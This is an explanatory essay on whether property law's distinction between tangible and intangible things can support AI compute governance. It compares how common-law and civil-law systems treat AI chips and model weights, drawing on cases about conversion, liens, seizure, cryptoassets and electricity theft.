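# Can the legal distinction between tangible and intangible property ground the governance of AI through chips?

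## What are AI chips and model weights, and how does property law sort them?

An AI chip is a processor built for the parallel arithmetic of training and running AI models. Model weights are the numbers that training sets inside a model. They are stored in a file, and without them the model's output is meaningless. Running an advanced AI system requires both. Customs officers can count the chips in a shipment, but weights can move between computers without any object changing hands. Property law has long drawn a similar distinction between tangible and intangible things. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips, partly to limit who can build powerful AI. Whether the legal distinction can support such a policy depends first on what chips and weights are.

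### Chips, training and running a model

The typical AI chip is a graphics processing unit (GPU), which engineers first developed to draw images on screens. A GPU performs many calculations at once, while an ordinary computer processor performs only a few at a time, according to the *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), which the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) wrote for Congress. Stacks of fast memory beside the GPU supply it with data. The term "AI chip" normally excludes graphics cards in gaming computers, and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) reserves it for high-end data center chips.

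The Bureau of Industry and Security, the agency that runs most US export controls, described what the chips do in training in a 2025 rule, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. The US government has since rescinded the rule, but the description still holds. Developers first write the model's architecture, a fixed arrangement of mathematical operations, in computer code. At this point the model turns any input into near-gibberish. The developers then feed it large quantities of data, while an algorithm measures how good the outputs are and adjusts the weights to improve them.

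For example, an operation might have two inputs, 4 and 2, and two weights, 0.5 and −0.25. The chip multiplies each input by its weight and adds the results: 0.5 × 4 − 0.25 × 2 = 1.5. If the right answer is 2, adjusting the first weight to 0.625 corrects the result, since 0.625 × 4 − 0.25 × 2 = 2. A real training run repeatedly makes tiny adjustments to billions or trillions of weights, which is why it takes so much hardware.

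Engineers call the quantity of arithmetic "compute" and measure it by the operations performed or by the capacity of the chips. California's SB 53, a 2025 statute on advanced AI whose definitions Counsel Stack reproduces, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A chip performing 10^15 operations per second would need about 3,200 years to reach that number. Twenty thousand such chips running continuously would need 58 days.

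Running a finished model, called inference, uses the same kind of arithmetic as training but does not change the weights. The operator loads the weights into the chips' memory, software converts a user's question into numbers, and the chips combine those numbers with the weights to produce an answer. One set of weights can serve many users, and an operator with enough chips can run many copies at once.

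### The weights file

A model's parameters are the numbers it learns in training. Strictly, the weights are only some of these, alongside "biases" and a few other values. Policy writers mostly ignore the difference and call the whole file "the weights". SB 53 also uses the term broadly, defining a model weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps turn inputs into outputs.

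The size of the file is the number of parameters times the space each one takes, so one trillion parameters at one byte each take up one trillion bytes, or one terabyte. In July 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2, a model with one trillion parameters, and Willison (2025), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Instruct*, put the download at 958.52 gigabytes. *Kimi K2 Instruct 0905*, Moonshot AI's documentation for a later version, lists an 8-bit (one-byte) storage format. A single external drive can hold a terabyte, and a one-gigabit-per-second connection can send it in a little over two hours.

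Newer models are larger. In November 2026, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. 问舟's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (2026), a report on the Chinese technology site IT Home, gives the file size as about 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits per parameter. Rounding each parameter to 4 bits shrinks the file to about 1.4 terabytes. The same report stresses that being able to download the file does not mean being able to use it, since no single machine with consumer graphics cards can realistically run the model. The model is also not tied to one maker's hardware. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that Huawei announced support for running it on Huawei's Ascend systems.

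The weights of open-weight and closed models are the same kind of file, but they differ in who can get a copy. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, so copies may sit on thousands of drives whose owners the developer has never heard of. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights secret on computers it controls or rents, and users reach the model through an app or a programming interface.

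### How property law sorts things

In law, "property" means a relation between a person and a thing, though in everyday speech it means the thing itself. *Digital assets as personal property* (2024), a consultation paper from the Law Commission, which proposes law reform in England and Wales, explains why the relation matters. A property right can in principle be enforced against anyone, whereas a contractual right can be enforced only against someone who has taken on a duty.

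Common-law systems, such as those of England and the United States, treat land separately and call nearly everything else a person can own personal property. Tangible personal property is property that people can touch and move, such as a laptop, and a single item of it is called a chattel. Intangible personal property, such as a share in a company, has no physical form. A paper certificate may record the share, but burning the certificate does not destroy the shareholder's stake.

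English law also has two older terms, "thing in possession" and "thing in action". A thing in possession is a tangible movable that a person can physically control, such as a bag of gold, the Law Commission's example. A thing in action is a right that its holder can enforce only through legal action, such as a debt. Unlike the gold, a debt exists only if there is somebody to claim against and a legal system willing to enforce the claim.

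In the 1885 case of *Colonial Bank v Whinney*, Lord Justice Fry said that every personal thing is either a thing in possession or a thing in action, and that nothing lies in between. The Law Commission considers this almost certainly wrong today, and doubts that it was ever right. Courts have treated milk quotas, carbon emission allowances and crypto-tokens as property although none of them fits neatly into either class. The clearest example is a crypto-token, which nobody can hold in the hand but which is more than a claim against someone, because it would keep working even if a law forbade it. Under the Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025, a thing can be property even if it fits neither class. "Intangible" is therefore a wider term than "thing in action".

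Civil-law systems, which descend from Roman law and prevail in continental Europe and Latin America, traditionally distinguish corporeal things, such as a book, from incorporeal things, such as the right to collect a sum of money.

An AI chip is easy to classify under all of these schemes. It is tangible personal property, a thing in possession and a corporeal movable, like a bag of gold. Weights are harder to classify. Like the crypto-token, they work whether or not any court recognizes a right in them, so they are not simply a claim, as a debt is. But a token's holder loses it when someone else takes it, while a developer whose weights someone copies still has them. Economists call a good rivalrous when one person's use of it prevents the same use by another. A chip is rivalrous because capacity occupied by one job is unavailable to others, but weights are not, because many people can use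 copies of the same numbers at once.

### The medium and the information

Each copy of a model's weights exists as a physical state of some device, such as magnetized spots on a disk or electric charges in a memory chip. While the model runs, a copy is held in the memory of the AI chips. These facts could be used to argue that weights are tangible. The English Court of Appeal considered a similar argument in *Your Response v Datateam* (2014), a dispute between a publisher and the company that managed its database. The company wanted to withhold the database until the publisher paid its fees, a remedy that requires possession of the thing withheld.

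The data manager argued, among other things, that the database existed in physical form on its server. According to Gowling WLG's *I want my data back*, Lord Justice Moore-Bick accepted that entering data physically changes the storage medium, much as writing changes a ledger. But he denied that this makes the information an object that anyone can possess apart from the medium. It also mattered that the publisher had sent the data electronically, so no equipment had passed between the two parties.

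Lord Justice Floyd, in a passage that Slaw's *More Thoughts on Information as Property* quotes, distinguished information from the physical medium that records it and the rights it gives rise to. The law treats the medium and the rights as property, he said, but "the information itself has never been". If a thief takes a drive holding a model's weights from a laboratory, the drive is a chattel and taking it is ordinary theft. The developer may also have rights connected with the weights, for example under a contract with an employee whose carelessness allowed the theft, and those rights are intangible property. On Floyd's reasoning, the trillion numbers on the drive would be no one's property. The case concerned a database and came eleven years before the 2025 Act, so a court might yet treat weights differently, although the information, the medium and the rights would still be distinct.

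Model weights can also move without the hardware that stores them. A courier who delivers a drive moves the medium and the information together. If a laboratory sends the file over a network, no object travels. The receiving device stores a copy, and the original stays where it was. Seizing a drive or a chip removes one copy from its holder but leaves any others in place. A chip's working memory loses its copy when the power goes off, so an official who unplugs a server and takes it may get the hardware without the weights.

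### Compute governance, and three claims about it

Compute governance is the attempt to influence who can develop or run AI by controlling, monitoring or allocating computing hardware. Export controls on chips are the best-known example. Other proposals include an international register of AI chips and a requirement that cloud companies, which rent out computing power, report very large training runs. Much of this has not yet been put into practice. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes controls built into the hardware as feasible in principle but "unevenly mature in practice". Sastry and colleagues, who gave the fullest early account of the approach, argue that compute is a good place to intervene because it is detectable, excludable (its holder can keep others from using it) and quantifiable, and because a few companies dominate key steps of its production. They present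 compute governance as only one part of AI governance.

They begin their case by contrasting tangible AI hardware with data, algorithms and trained models, which they describe as "easily shareable, non-rivalrous intangible goods" and so hard to control. The contrast sounds like property law, and it readily suggests that the distinction between tangible and intangible property grounds compute governance. That claim can mean at least three different things.

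- The power claim: the state's legal power over AI depends on there being a tangible object, such as a chip, for the law to act upon.
- The control claim: tangibility is what makes the control of chips work in practice.
- The reach claim: control of chips extends to the weights, including weights that chips have trained and weights that someone has copied.

The power claim is about law, and one clear case of a state lawfully regulating an intangible would count against it. The control claim is about cause and effect, so testing it requires asking whether chips are easy to police because they are physical or for some other reason, such as the small number of firms that can make them. The reach claim is about both chips and weights, and it could be true in some situations and false in others. For example, a rule might govern the use of weights on a chip in a licensed data center but have no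 effect on the same weights on a drive abroad.

None of the claims entails another. A legislature might have full power to license the transfer of weights and still prefer to regulate chips, because inspectors can find chips. The rescinded 2025 rule covered both, with separate controls on chips and on the weights of the most advanced closed models. Officials might also track every advanced chip in the world and still have no control over a file of weights that left the data center the year before. Someone who accepts only the control claim has a reason to regulate chips but needs a further argument to reach any conclusion about weights.

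## What can an owner do with a chip that cannot be done with a file of weights?

Only one party can have a particular AI chip at a time. An owner trying to recover a stolen chip relies on this fact, as do customs officers who confiscate smuggled ones. Common-law systems base many of an owner's remedies on it, under the name of possession. Some of these remedies fail for weights because weights are intangible, and others fail because weights can be copied. Judges or a legislature could extend a remedy to intangible things, but no ruling can make the developer's copy of a leaked file the only one again.

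### Possessing a chip

At common law, a person possesses a chattel by physically controlling it and intending to do so. Control does not require touch. *Data Property* (Grimmelmann and Mulligan, 2023) gives the example of an apple in an apartment, which the person with the keys possesses because they decide who gets in. Similarly, a company that locks its data center and decides who may open the racks possesses the servers inside.

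Possession is separate from ownership. Someone who sends a server away for repair still owns it while the repairer possesses it. If the server is stolen, the owner can ask a court to order its return. American lawyers call this claim replevin, and English courts can make a similar order under the Torts (Interference with Goods) Act 1977, or award damages instead. Serial numbers help because the owner has to show that the server found is the one that was stolen.

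The owner can also sue for conversion, which means dealing with another person's chattel in a way that is inconsistent with the owner's rights. Liability is strict, so a dealer who buys a stolen server in good faith and resells it has still converted it, and will usually owe the owner its full value.

The repairer in this example is a bailee, someone who holds goods that belong to another. A bailee must take reasonable care of the goods and give them back, but a repairer can keep them until the customer pays, a right called a possessory lien. Olswang's *Tangible vs intangible* gives the classic examples of the dry cleaner and the car mechanic. The lien is effective because the repairer can keep the server from the customer without going to court.

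The owner of a chip can also pledge it. In a pledge, the borrower hands over a chattel as security for a loan, as in a pawnshop. But a chip earns nothing in a lender's vault, so lenders usually leave the chips with the borrower and take a security interest, which is a right to recover the debt from the chips if the borrower fails to pay. CoreWeave, an American company that rents out AI computing power, announced a $2.3 billion loan facility of this kind in August 2023, with its Nvidia chips as collateral.

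In the United States, Article 9 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that the states have adopted, governs such loans. After a default, the lender can take the equipment without going to court if it does so peacefully. It can also disable the equipment and sell it where it stands, which helps when the collateral is servers wired into a building. The lender still bears the risk that the chips will lose value. If the borrower owes $50 million at default and newer chips have pushed the sale price down to $40 million, the lender is $10 million short.

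Article 9 also covers intangible property, so a developer could offer its rights in a model's weights as collateral. When a lender repossesses a chip after a default, the borrower no longer has it. With data, though, the lender can gain a copy while the borrower keeps another "squirreled away somewhere", as Grimmelmann and Mulligan point out. A buyer would pay less for weights that the defaulting developer might still be running.

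### Seizure by the state

Officials who seize an object take it into custody, for example as evidence or because someone imported it illegally. Forfeiture goes further and transfers ownership to the state. Both powers can also apply to intangible things, as the case of the file-sharing site MegaUpload shows.

In January 2012, after the United States accused Megaupload of large-scale copyright infringement, police in New Zealand arrested its founder, Kim Dotcom, and seized a fleet of luxury cars. According to Grimmelmann and Mulligan, authorities in Hong Kong froze the company's bank accounts, and American authorities seized its domain name and ordered hosting companies to disconnect its servers. Bank balances and domain names are intangible, but the authorities could reach them because a bank controls access to an account and a registry decides where a domain name leads. This counts against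 a general rule that the state can act only on tangible objects, though it leaves open whether the state can reach an intangible asset that no bank, registry or similar intermediary controls.

The disconnected servers also held files belonging to millions of users. One user, the sports videographer Kyle Goodwin, lost access to his videos on the servers at about the same time as his own hard drive crashed, which left him without a copy. A user with a second copy at home would have lost only a backup. The effect of a hardware seizure on data therefore depends on where else the data is stored, which officials may be unable to find out.

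### English law before 2025

In *Colonial Bank v Whinney* (1885), Lord Justice Fry said that every personal thing is either in possession or in action. The case concerned a shareholder who had deposited share certificates with a bank as security for a debt and then gone bankrupt. Whether the bank could keep the shares depended on whether they were things in action. Fry thought they were, and the House of Lords agreed the following year. If, as this two-way division implies, everything intangible belongs in the same class as debts, then remedies designed for things in possession are unavailable for any of it.

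In *OBG v Allan* (2007), the House of Lords confirmed by three to two that conversion does not extend to contractual claims. Receivers, who take over a company's assets on behalf of a lender, had acted in good faith under an appointment that turned out to be invalid. The company argued that they had converted its contractual claims as well as its physical goods, and sought compensation for both.

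In *Ping Fai Yuen v Fun Yung Li*, a High Court judgment about Bitcoin, Mr Justice Cotter (2026) sets out the reasoning on both sides. Lord Hoffmann's main concern was that extending conversion would have imposed strict liability, making honest receivers liable without any fault. English law is cautious about making people pay for purely financial losses, and usually requires them to have intended some wrong. Lord Hoffmann and Lord Walker also relied on the 1977 Act, in which Parliament had defined "goods" to exclude things in action. Lord Nicholls, dissenting, would have extended conversion to contractual rights, and saw no principled reason to treat some kinds of contractual right differently from others. Lady Hale, also dissenting, argued that once the law recognizes something as property, it should provide a proprietary remedy for taking it.

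Lord Hoffmann's concern is less persuasive where someone knowingly steals a file. But the majority treated conversion as a wrong against chattels only, so a person who steals an intangible thing is no more liable for conversion than one who receives it honestly.

The data manager in *Your Response v Datateam* (2014) lost its claim to a lien for unpaid fees because of the same division. The data manager could lock the publisher out of its database, much as a mechanic can lock a car in a garage, but the Court of Appeal held that this was not enough. As Pinsent Masons summarizes the ruling, a person can control electronic information but cannot possess it, and a lien requires possession. The digest *Your Response Ltd v Datateam Business Media Ltd* adds that nobody can sue for conversion of a database and that bailiffs cannot seize one to satisfy a court judgment.

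According to Mondaq's *Intangible property, such as electronic databases, may not be subject to liens*, the judges saw a powerful case for recognizing possession of digitized materials but thought that Parliament should make the change. Under the ruling, a company hosting a weights file might be able to block the developer's access, but it could not justify doing so by claiming a mechanic's lien.

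### How far American courts have gone

American courts have been more willing to extend conversion to intangible property. In *Kremen v Cohen* (2003), a fraudster used a forged letter to get a domain name transferred away from the person who registered it. A federal appeals court, applying California law, held that the registration company could be liable for conversion even though it relied on the letter in good faith. Lord Hoffmann discussed the case in *OBG* and called such strict liability "foreign to English law".

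The New York Court of Appeals applied conversion to electronic records in *Thyroff v Nationwide* (2007). Louis Thyroff, an insurance agent, kept personal emails and customer data on a computer system leased from the insurer Nationwide. When Nationwide ended the contract, it took back its hardware and cut off Thyroff's access. Nationwide was entitled to the computers, so the claim depended on the data alone. The court allowed the claim, reasoning that a document on a hard drive has the same value as a paper one in a filing cabinet.

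In both cases the claimant had lost access. A domain name leads to only one destination at a time, and Thyroff could no longer reach the records. Copying a file does not cause this kind of loss, and courts that have considered copying alone have mostly rejected conversion claims. *Capturing Intangibles in a Property Restatement* (Newman and Smith, 2024) cites *Casillas v Berkshire Hathaway* (2022), in which a California appeals court held that unauthorized copying of electronic files was not a property tort. The ruling matters for weights because several leading AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, are based in California. Some decisions point the other way. In 2011 a federal court in Washington state refused to dismiss a conversion claim over electronic data that the claimant still had, although it did not decide whether the claim would succeed.

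*Thyroff* has had a mixed reception. Grimmelmann and Mulligan report that courts in Arkansas and Massachusetts have accepted claims for conversion of electronic data. A Tennessee court and federal courts applying Texas and Wisconsin law have declined to do so.

A developer might instead argue that a copyist interfered with its server, which is certainly a chattel. The claim would be trespass to chattels, which covers interference less serious than conversion. In *Intel v Hamidi* (2003), the California Supreme Court ruled that this claim requires harm to the computers or to the owner's use of them. Ken Hamidi, a former Intel employee, had emailed thousands of the company's staff to criticize its employment practices. Intel complained that the emails wasted employees' time, but they had not damaged its computers or stopped them from working properly, so its claim failed.

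Copying weights would often fail the same test, because the server can carry on with its other work while the file is being copied. The developer may suffer an enormous loss, but the server is in the same condition afterwards as it was before.

Data owners have a stronger claim when they hand a machine to someone who then destroys the data on it. In *Bridge Tower Dental v Meridian Computer Center* (2012), the Idaho Supreme Court applied the law of bailment to a computer company that had wiped a dental practice's hard drive, and held the company responsible for negligence. The practice could rely on its rights in the drive to recover for the loss of its data, which it could not have done if someone had merely copied its records.

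### The 2025 Act and the first cases

The Law Commission's answer to Fry's two-way division became section 1 of the UK's *Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025*. The Act came into force in England and Wales and in Northern Ireland on 2 December 2025.

Section 1 is worded negatively: a thing is not prevented from being property merely because it fits neither of the two older classes. The section does not define a third category, list its members or give their owners any particular remedy. The Law Commission's *The Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025 has received Royal Assent* explains that this was deliberate and that the courts are to work out both the boundaries of the category and the rights that come with it. Separate proposals on using crypto-tokens as collateral were still under consideration when the Act passed. A developer could cite section 1 in arguing that weights are property,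 but would need other grounds to show that they qualify.

The early cases concern things that behave differently from weights. *Three Months On* (Vora, 2026) describes *R v Lakeman* (2026), in which the Court of Appeal held that gold pieces in the online game RuneScape were property under the Theft Act 1968. The court found the gold pieces rivalrous but confined its ruling to criminal law. A game company can create as much gold as it likes, so the pieces are not scarce in the way that real gold is. But a piece leaves one player's account when it moves to another's, while copying a file leaves the original in place.

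In *Yuen v Li*, decided in March 2026, the court considered whether the Act allowed a claim in conversion for Bitcoin. The claimant owned about 2,323 Bitcoin, worth roughly £160 million to £180 million. He alleged that his estranged wife had secretly recorded him to learn the 24-word phrase that gave access to the Bitcoin, and had then transferred it. His lawyers argued that since Bitcoin was recognized as property, it should have the same protection in tort as other personal property.

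Cotter rejected the argument and struck out the claim in conversion. Both sides accepted that Bitcoin was property, but the judge held that *OBG*, a House of Lords decision that binds the High Court, still confined conversion to tangible things. So although Bitcoin is rivalrous and an owner loses it when it is taken, the owner cannot sue in conversion in England because Bitcoin is intangible. DLA Piper's *Conversion and Cryptoassets* (2026) notes that owners can still bring other proprietary claims.

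One of these is a proprietary restitutionary claim, in which owners enforce their existing rights in an asset that someone else now holds. Cotter refers to a 2012 case in which a company used such a claim to recover after a fraudster took its EU emissions permits. The owner traces the asset from one holder to the next. This works for Bitcoin, which leaves one address when it arrives at another. It is much harder with copied weights, because the developer still has the original file and the defendant holds a new copy.

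The judgment also deals with trespass to goods, in a passage closer to the theft of weights. The access phrase related to a small device on which the claimant stored the key to the Bitcoin. Cotter quotes *Clerk & Lindsell*, a leading textbook on English tort law, which suggests that altering data on a computer should count as trespass because it changes the physical configuration of the disk. *Clerk & Lindsell* treats mere access to data as a harder case. As Cotter understood the allegations, the wife had copied or used the data without touching the device or changing what was on it. He could not see how a trespass claim would succeed on those facts, but gave the claimant seven days to apply to amend it.

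By the claimant's account, copying the phrase took nothing from him. He lost the Bitcoin only when someone used the phrase to transfer it. But a person who steals model weights has what they wanted as soon as the copy is complete.

Cotter did leave room for a new tort resembling conversion. The Law Commission had suggested one for cases such as the deliberate destruction of a crypto-token, where the owner has nobody to recover the token from because no one received it. A court could extend the idea to someone who deletes a developer's only copy of its weights. Extending it to copying would be a much bigger step, because the developer would still have the weights.

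### Why a token passes and a weights file fails

According to the Law Commission, the two main features of a third-category thing are that it exists independently of any particular person or legal system and that it is rivalrous. Weights have the first feature but are not rivalrous.

A crypto-token is rivalrous even though it too consists of data. Seng and Low explain why in *Data Objects*, a reply from Singapore to supporters of property in data. The valuable thing is an entry in a shared ledger. Downloading the whole ledger gives no control over the tokens in it, and a token's holder doesn't need a copy. To spend a token, the holder has to get the network to accept a new entry, after which the holder cannot spend that token again. Bitcoin's inventor needed the ledger because ordinary files can be duplicated, which would let someone spend the same digital coin twice.

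Nothing similar limits the use of weights, but a developer whose weights leak does lose exclusivity. While the weights were secret, it alone could offer the model, and now it has a competitor. Newman and Smith accept that keeping an invention secret gives a person something like possession of it, and that trade secret law protects this position, but they add that the comparison no longer holds once the invention becomes public. The weights of an open-weight model are public from the start, so its developer does not have even this substitute for possession.

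The Act does not contain the Law Commission's criteria, and a court could still decide that some non-rivalrous things are property. But the Commission did not recommend property status for ordinary digital files, as Seng and Low point out, and the cases so far have relied on rivalrousness.

### The dispute over property in data

Grimmelmann and Mulligan think the law should recognize property in data, and they try to avoid the problem of copying by redefining possession. On their account, people possess data when they control at least one "instance" of it, meaning a physical object that stores it. A developer with weights in two data centers and on a backup drive has three instances but possesses one thing, the data. Someone else who obtains a copy also possesses the data.

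People are therefore dispossessed of a file only when they lose control of every copy. If a hacker wipes both data centers and the backup drive, the developer should be able to sue for conversion. If the backup survives, the hacker has committed a lesser wrong, and the developer can claim for the cost and delay of restoring the files. A cloud company that stores the weights would be a bailee of the data and would have to take care of it and let the customer retrieve it.

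Grimmelmann and Mulligan state that their proposal adds no liability for copying. If someone breaks into a computer to copy a file, the developer already has claims under computer-misuse and trade secret law. They argue that a general property right against copying would become an unlimited intellectual property right and make people afraid to use material that ought to be free.

Johan David Michels and Christopher Millard reach a similar position for English law with a different argument. Their article *The New Things* (2022), quoted at length in barnoldlaw's *Digital Property* (2022), accepts that information is not property but argues that a digital file is a distinct virtual object, which one person can control to the exclusion of others. Their main example is a company that stores its customer database with a cloud provider and is then locked out. The company could recover paper records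 in that situation, and they think it should be able to recover a file too. Their later paper, *Property Rights in Virtual Things*, proposes that whoever controls a file should have a claim to it against people who interfere with it, with return of the file or damages as the remedy.

Grimmelmann and Mulligan prefer to treat the data, rather than the file, as the thing a developer would own. They imagine a hacker who downloads a video, uploads an identical copy and deletes the original. The original file is gone, but its owner has hardly lost anything. Model weights also fit this view, because developers usually split a large model across many files, and its weights are spread over the memory of many chips while it runs. But the data is hard to define too. Rounding every parameter from 16 bits to 4 changes most of the stored numbers, yet users would still regard the result as the same model.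 A court would have to decide how much a set of weights can change before it becomes a different thing.

Seng and Low consider both proposals mistaken. They argue that Grimmelmann and Mulligan's idea of data, which depends on what people commonly regard as a thing, is too vague for English law. Under a 1965 House of Lords test, a property right must be definable and identifiable by third parties. The rounded model example shows that this difficulty is real, although courts answer similar questions when they decide whether one work copies another under copyright law.

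Seng and Low object that Michels and Millard's argument from control is circular. On that argument, a person owns a file because they control it, yet in the cloud example the provider has practical control, and property is meant to override it. They write that "practical control sometimes confers property but is sometimes constrained by it". They also argue that files are not truly rivalrous, and that a legal system that pretended otherwise would soon lose respect. They consider the crypto-token cases unhelpful because a ledger entry and a file have little in common apart from being digital.

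The circularity objection is less damaging than it looks. A car owner who leaves the car with a mechanic gives up control but keeps the right to have it back, and there is no paradox in that. The law only needs a rule for deciding whose earlier control counts. The rivalry objection is stronger but mainly affects claims about copying. A customer locked out of its only copy of a file has suffered much the same loss as Thyroff, whether or not files in general are rivalrous.

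Newman and Smith, who are helping to draft the new American restatement of property law, take a position in between. They would allow claims for conversion of some intangibles, but only where the owner has lost all access. They reject a broader definition of possession because it could turn every unauthorized copy into a property tort, creating what they call "back-door intellectual property". Newman (2024), in *Getting Possessive About Data*, agrees that a file can be property even though it is intangible. He thinks the difficulty is that nobody needs exclusive control of a file to use it. Marinotti (2022), in *Possessing Intangibles*, separates possession further from physical things, arguing that the purpose of possession is to tell other people who has a claim to what. On that theory a developer might possess its weights by making its claim clear, but that would not stop anyone from copying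 them.

The participants therefore disagree much more about deletion and lockouts than about copying. Neither Grimmelmann and Mulligan nor Newman and Smith would say that a person who still has a file has been deprived of it. If English courts adopted either proposal tomorrow, a developer would have better protection against an attacker who encrypted its weights and demanded a ransom, but no new property claim against one who quietly copied them. Reclassifying weights as property would not alone close the gap in the reach claim, the idea that control of chips extends to weights.

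### A stolen server and a copied file

Suppose a laboratory owns a $300,000 server with eight AI chips and has used it as security for a loan. A contractor steals the server and sells it for $150,000 to a dealer who believes the sale is legitimate. A week later, another contractor copies the laboratory's one-terabyte weights file over the network and sells the copy for $150,000 to a software company that also believes the sale is legitimate.

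| | Stolen server | Copied weights file |
|---|---|---|
| What the laboratory can still use | Its other servers, but not this one | The whole model |
| Getting it back | A court can order the dealer to return the server | A returned copy gives the laboratory nothing that it lacks |
| Conversion | The honest dealer may owe the full $300,000 | No claim in England, and probably none in California |
| The lender | Can claim the server from the dealer after a default | If it has security over the weights, can still take a copy, but one worth less |
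| Police seizure | Takes the server out of use | Removes one copy and leaves any others |

The dealer paid $150,000 for the server and must now hand it over or pay twice that amount. It can recover its loss only from the thief, who may have disappeared. The common law accepts this harsh result because only one of two innocent parties can have the server. The software company and the laboratory, by contrast, can both run the model. Grimmelmann and Mulligan read the American law of restitution as allowing an innocent buyer who paid for data to keep using it. The laboratory would have to rely on other law, such as trade secret protection, which may depend on what the company knew.

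The case would be different if the contractor, after making the copy, also deleted the file from the laboratory's server and destroyed its backups. The laboratory could no longer run its own model, so its loss would be much closer to the loss of the stolen server. A New York court could treat it as conversion under *Thyroff*. An English court would still have to follow *OBG*, but the laboratory could argue that erasing its drives was a trespass to them, or ask for the new tort that Cotter left open. An order to return the file would also help the laboratory now, but the software company could comply within hours by sending a copy, and would still have the model afterwards.

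## How do civil-law systems treat things that have no physical form?

In most civil-law countries, a code defines what counts as a "thing", whereas English judges worked out what counts as property one dispute at a time. Under these codes, an owner's strongest remedies apply only to things. A server full of AI chips meets every code's definition, but a file of model weights falls outside the German, Japanese and Dutch ones. Austrian and French law have wider categories that might include the file, but they reserve many of an owner's remedies for physical objects.

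### Gaius's two kinds of thing

*The Four Commentaries of Gaius*, a second-century textbook by a Roman jurist, divides things into corporeal and incorporeal. Corporeal things are those that people can touch, such as land, clothing, gold and, in Roman law, a slave. Incorporeal things consist "merely of rights". Gaius's examples are inheritances, obligations and usufructs (rights to use someone else's property and keep what it produces). An inheritance is incorporeal even if it includes a field, because the inheritance itself is the heir's right to succeed to the estate.

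The distinction affected how Romans transferred property. They could transfer ownership of many corporeal things by handing them over, but Gaius observed that nobody can do this with an incorporeal thing.

Gaius divided things into tangible objects and rights, and had no class for information. Model weights are not tangible and are not a right, so they fit neither class. A modern code that recognizes "incorporeal things" may therefore still exclude weights if its drafters meant only rights.

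### Codes that require a physical object

Under section 90 of the German Civil Code, only corporeal objects are things. Article 85 of the Japanese Civil Code has the same rule, and article 3:2 of the Dutch Civil Code defines things as corporeal objects that people can control. Dutch law also has a wider category of "goods", which adds rights with a monetary value, such as debts. A weights file is neither a corporeal object nor a right, so it falls outside this wider category too.

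In all three countries, full ownership is a right in a thing. Owners can use the thing as they like within the law, keep others from using it, and demand it back from whoever has it, a claim civil lawyers call vindication. Possession also requires a thing, so the quick remedies against someone who takes a server by force or stealth do not extend to a file.

The Japanese term *shoyūken*, translated as "ownership", covers only tangible things, according to *Tokyo District Court ruling on the ownership of bitcoins* (2015), a post on a legal blog. The English word is broader, since English speakers talk about owning a patent, but nobody in Japan speaks of *shoyūken* in one. When a Japanese court denies *shoyūken* in something, that doesn't mean the thing is worthless or that no law applies to it.

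The codes also protect some honest buyers. In Germany, someone who buys a server in good faith from a person who had only rented it becomes the owner, and the original owner has to pursue the seller. The rule does not help the buyer of a stolen server.

German law protects data indirectly, through the device that stores it. In 1995 the appeal court in Karlsruhe held that destroying the data on someone's storage medium damages the medium itself. The laboratory could rely on this ruling if an intruder wiped its drives, but not if the intruder only copied the data, because copying doesn't alter the drive.

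### Codes that admit incorporeal things

Section 285 of the Austrian Civil Code of 1811 is much broader. It treats as a thing everything that is distinct from a person and serves human use. A weights file seems to qualify, since it is separate from any person and useful. But section 292, which divides things into corporeal and incorporeal, gives hunting rights, fishing rights and "all other rights" as its examples of incorporeal things. An Austrian court could read these examples as limiting incorporeal things to rights, in which case weights would fit neither category, as in Gaius's scheme.

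Even if Austrian law treats model weights as a thing, their developer might gain little, because Austrian lawyers mostly apply the owner's claim for return and the rules on good-faith buyers only to corporeal things. Although Austrian law defines "thing" more broadly than German law does, the remedies have about the same scope in both countries.

The French Civil Code sorts property into movables and immovables without requiring that it be physical, and it counts debts and company shares as movables. In 2018 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, classed bitcoin as incorporeal movable property in a tax case. Under Article 2276 of the Code, possession of a movable is as good as title, which protects honest buyers. But in 2006 the Cour de cassation, the highest court for civil and criminal cases, confined that rule to corporeal movables in a dispute over a license to sell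 alcohol.

### Stealing electricity

When electric power arrived, German courts had to decide whether a valuable thing without physical form could be stolen. People were drawing current without permission, and prosecutors charged them with theft, which required a movable thing. In 1896 and 1899 the Reichsgericht, then the country's highest court, held that electricity was not one. Taking a neighbor's lighting gas, by contrast, was theft, because gas occupies space. *Strafbare Entziehung elektrischer Energie durch Aufladen eines Mobiltelefons* (Brodowski 2010) notes that German law students still learn the episode as the standard illustration of the principle that judges may not stretch a criminal offense to cover a merely similar case.

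The legislature reacted quickly. According to Reichstagsprotokolle's *Elektrizität*, an index to the parliamentary record, a bill had its first reading on 27 February 1900 and became law on 9 April. The *Gesetz betr. die Bestrafung der Entziehung elektrischer Arbeit* (1900) made it a crime to draw power from someone else's installation through a conductor not meant for that purpose, with intent to appropriate the power unlawfully. The offense is now section 248c of the Criminal Code, and Brodowski cites 882 cases in 2007.

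Brodowski points out that nobody can own electricity under German civil law even now, so a court applying section 248c asks who had the right to use it. Parliament protected something valuable without first making it a thing or property. This counts against the power claim, the idea that the state's legal power depends on a tangible object.

Some German writers think the statute is unnecessary because electrons are matter and people can therefore steal them. Brodowski replies that the tiny movements of electrons in a circuit largely cancel out, and that the offender instead takes the use of energy. A similar reply works against the argument that weights are tangible because a memory chip stores them as electric charges. Someone who copies the weights leaves the laboratory's charges where they are and sets up new ones elsewhere.

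The Dutch Supreme Court reached the opposite result in 1921 without any new statute. A dentist in The Hague had sometimes stopped the electricity meter to use power for free. The court held that electricity was a "good" that a person could steal. *Digitale vermogensdelicten in het Wetboek van Strafrecht* (ten Voorde, 2018) lists the court's reasons. Electricity has an existence of its own, and people can generate, store and transfer it. It has value because obtaining it takes money and effort. It can also pass from one person's control to another's.

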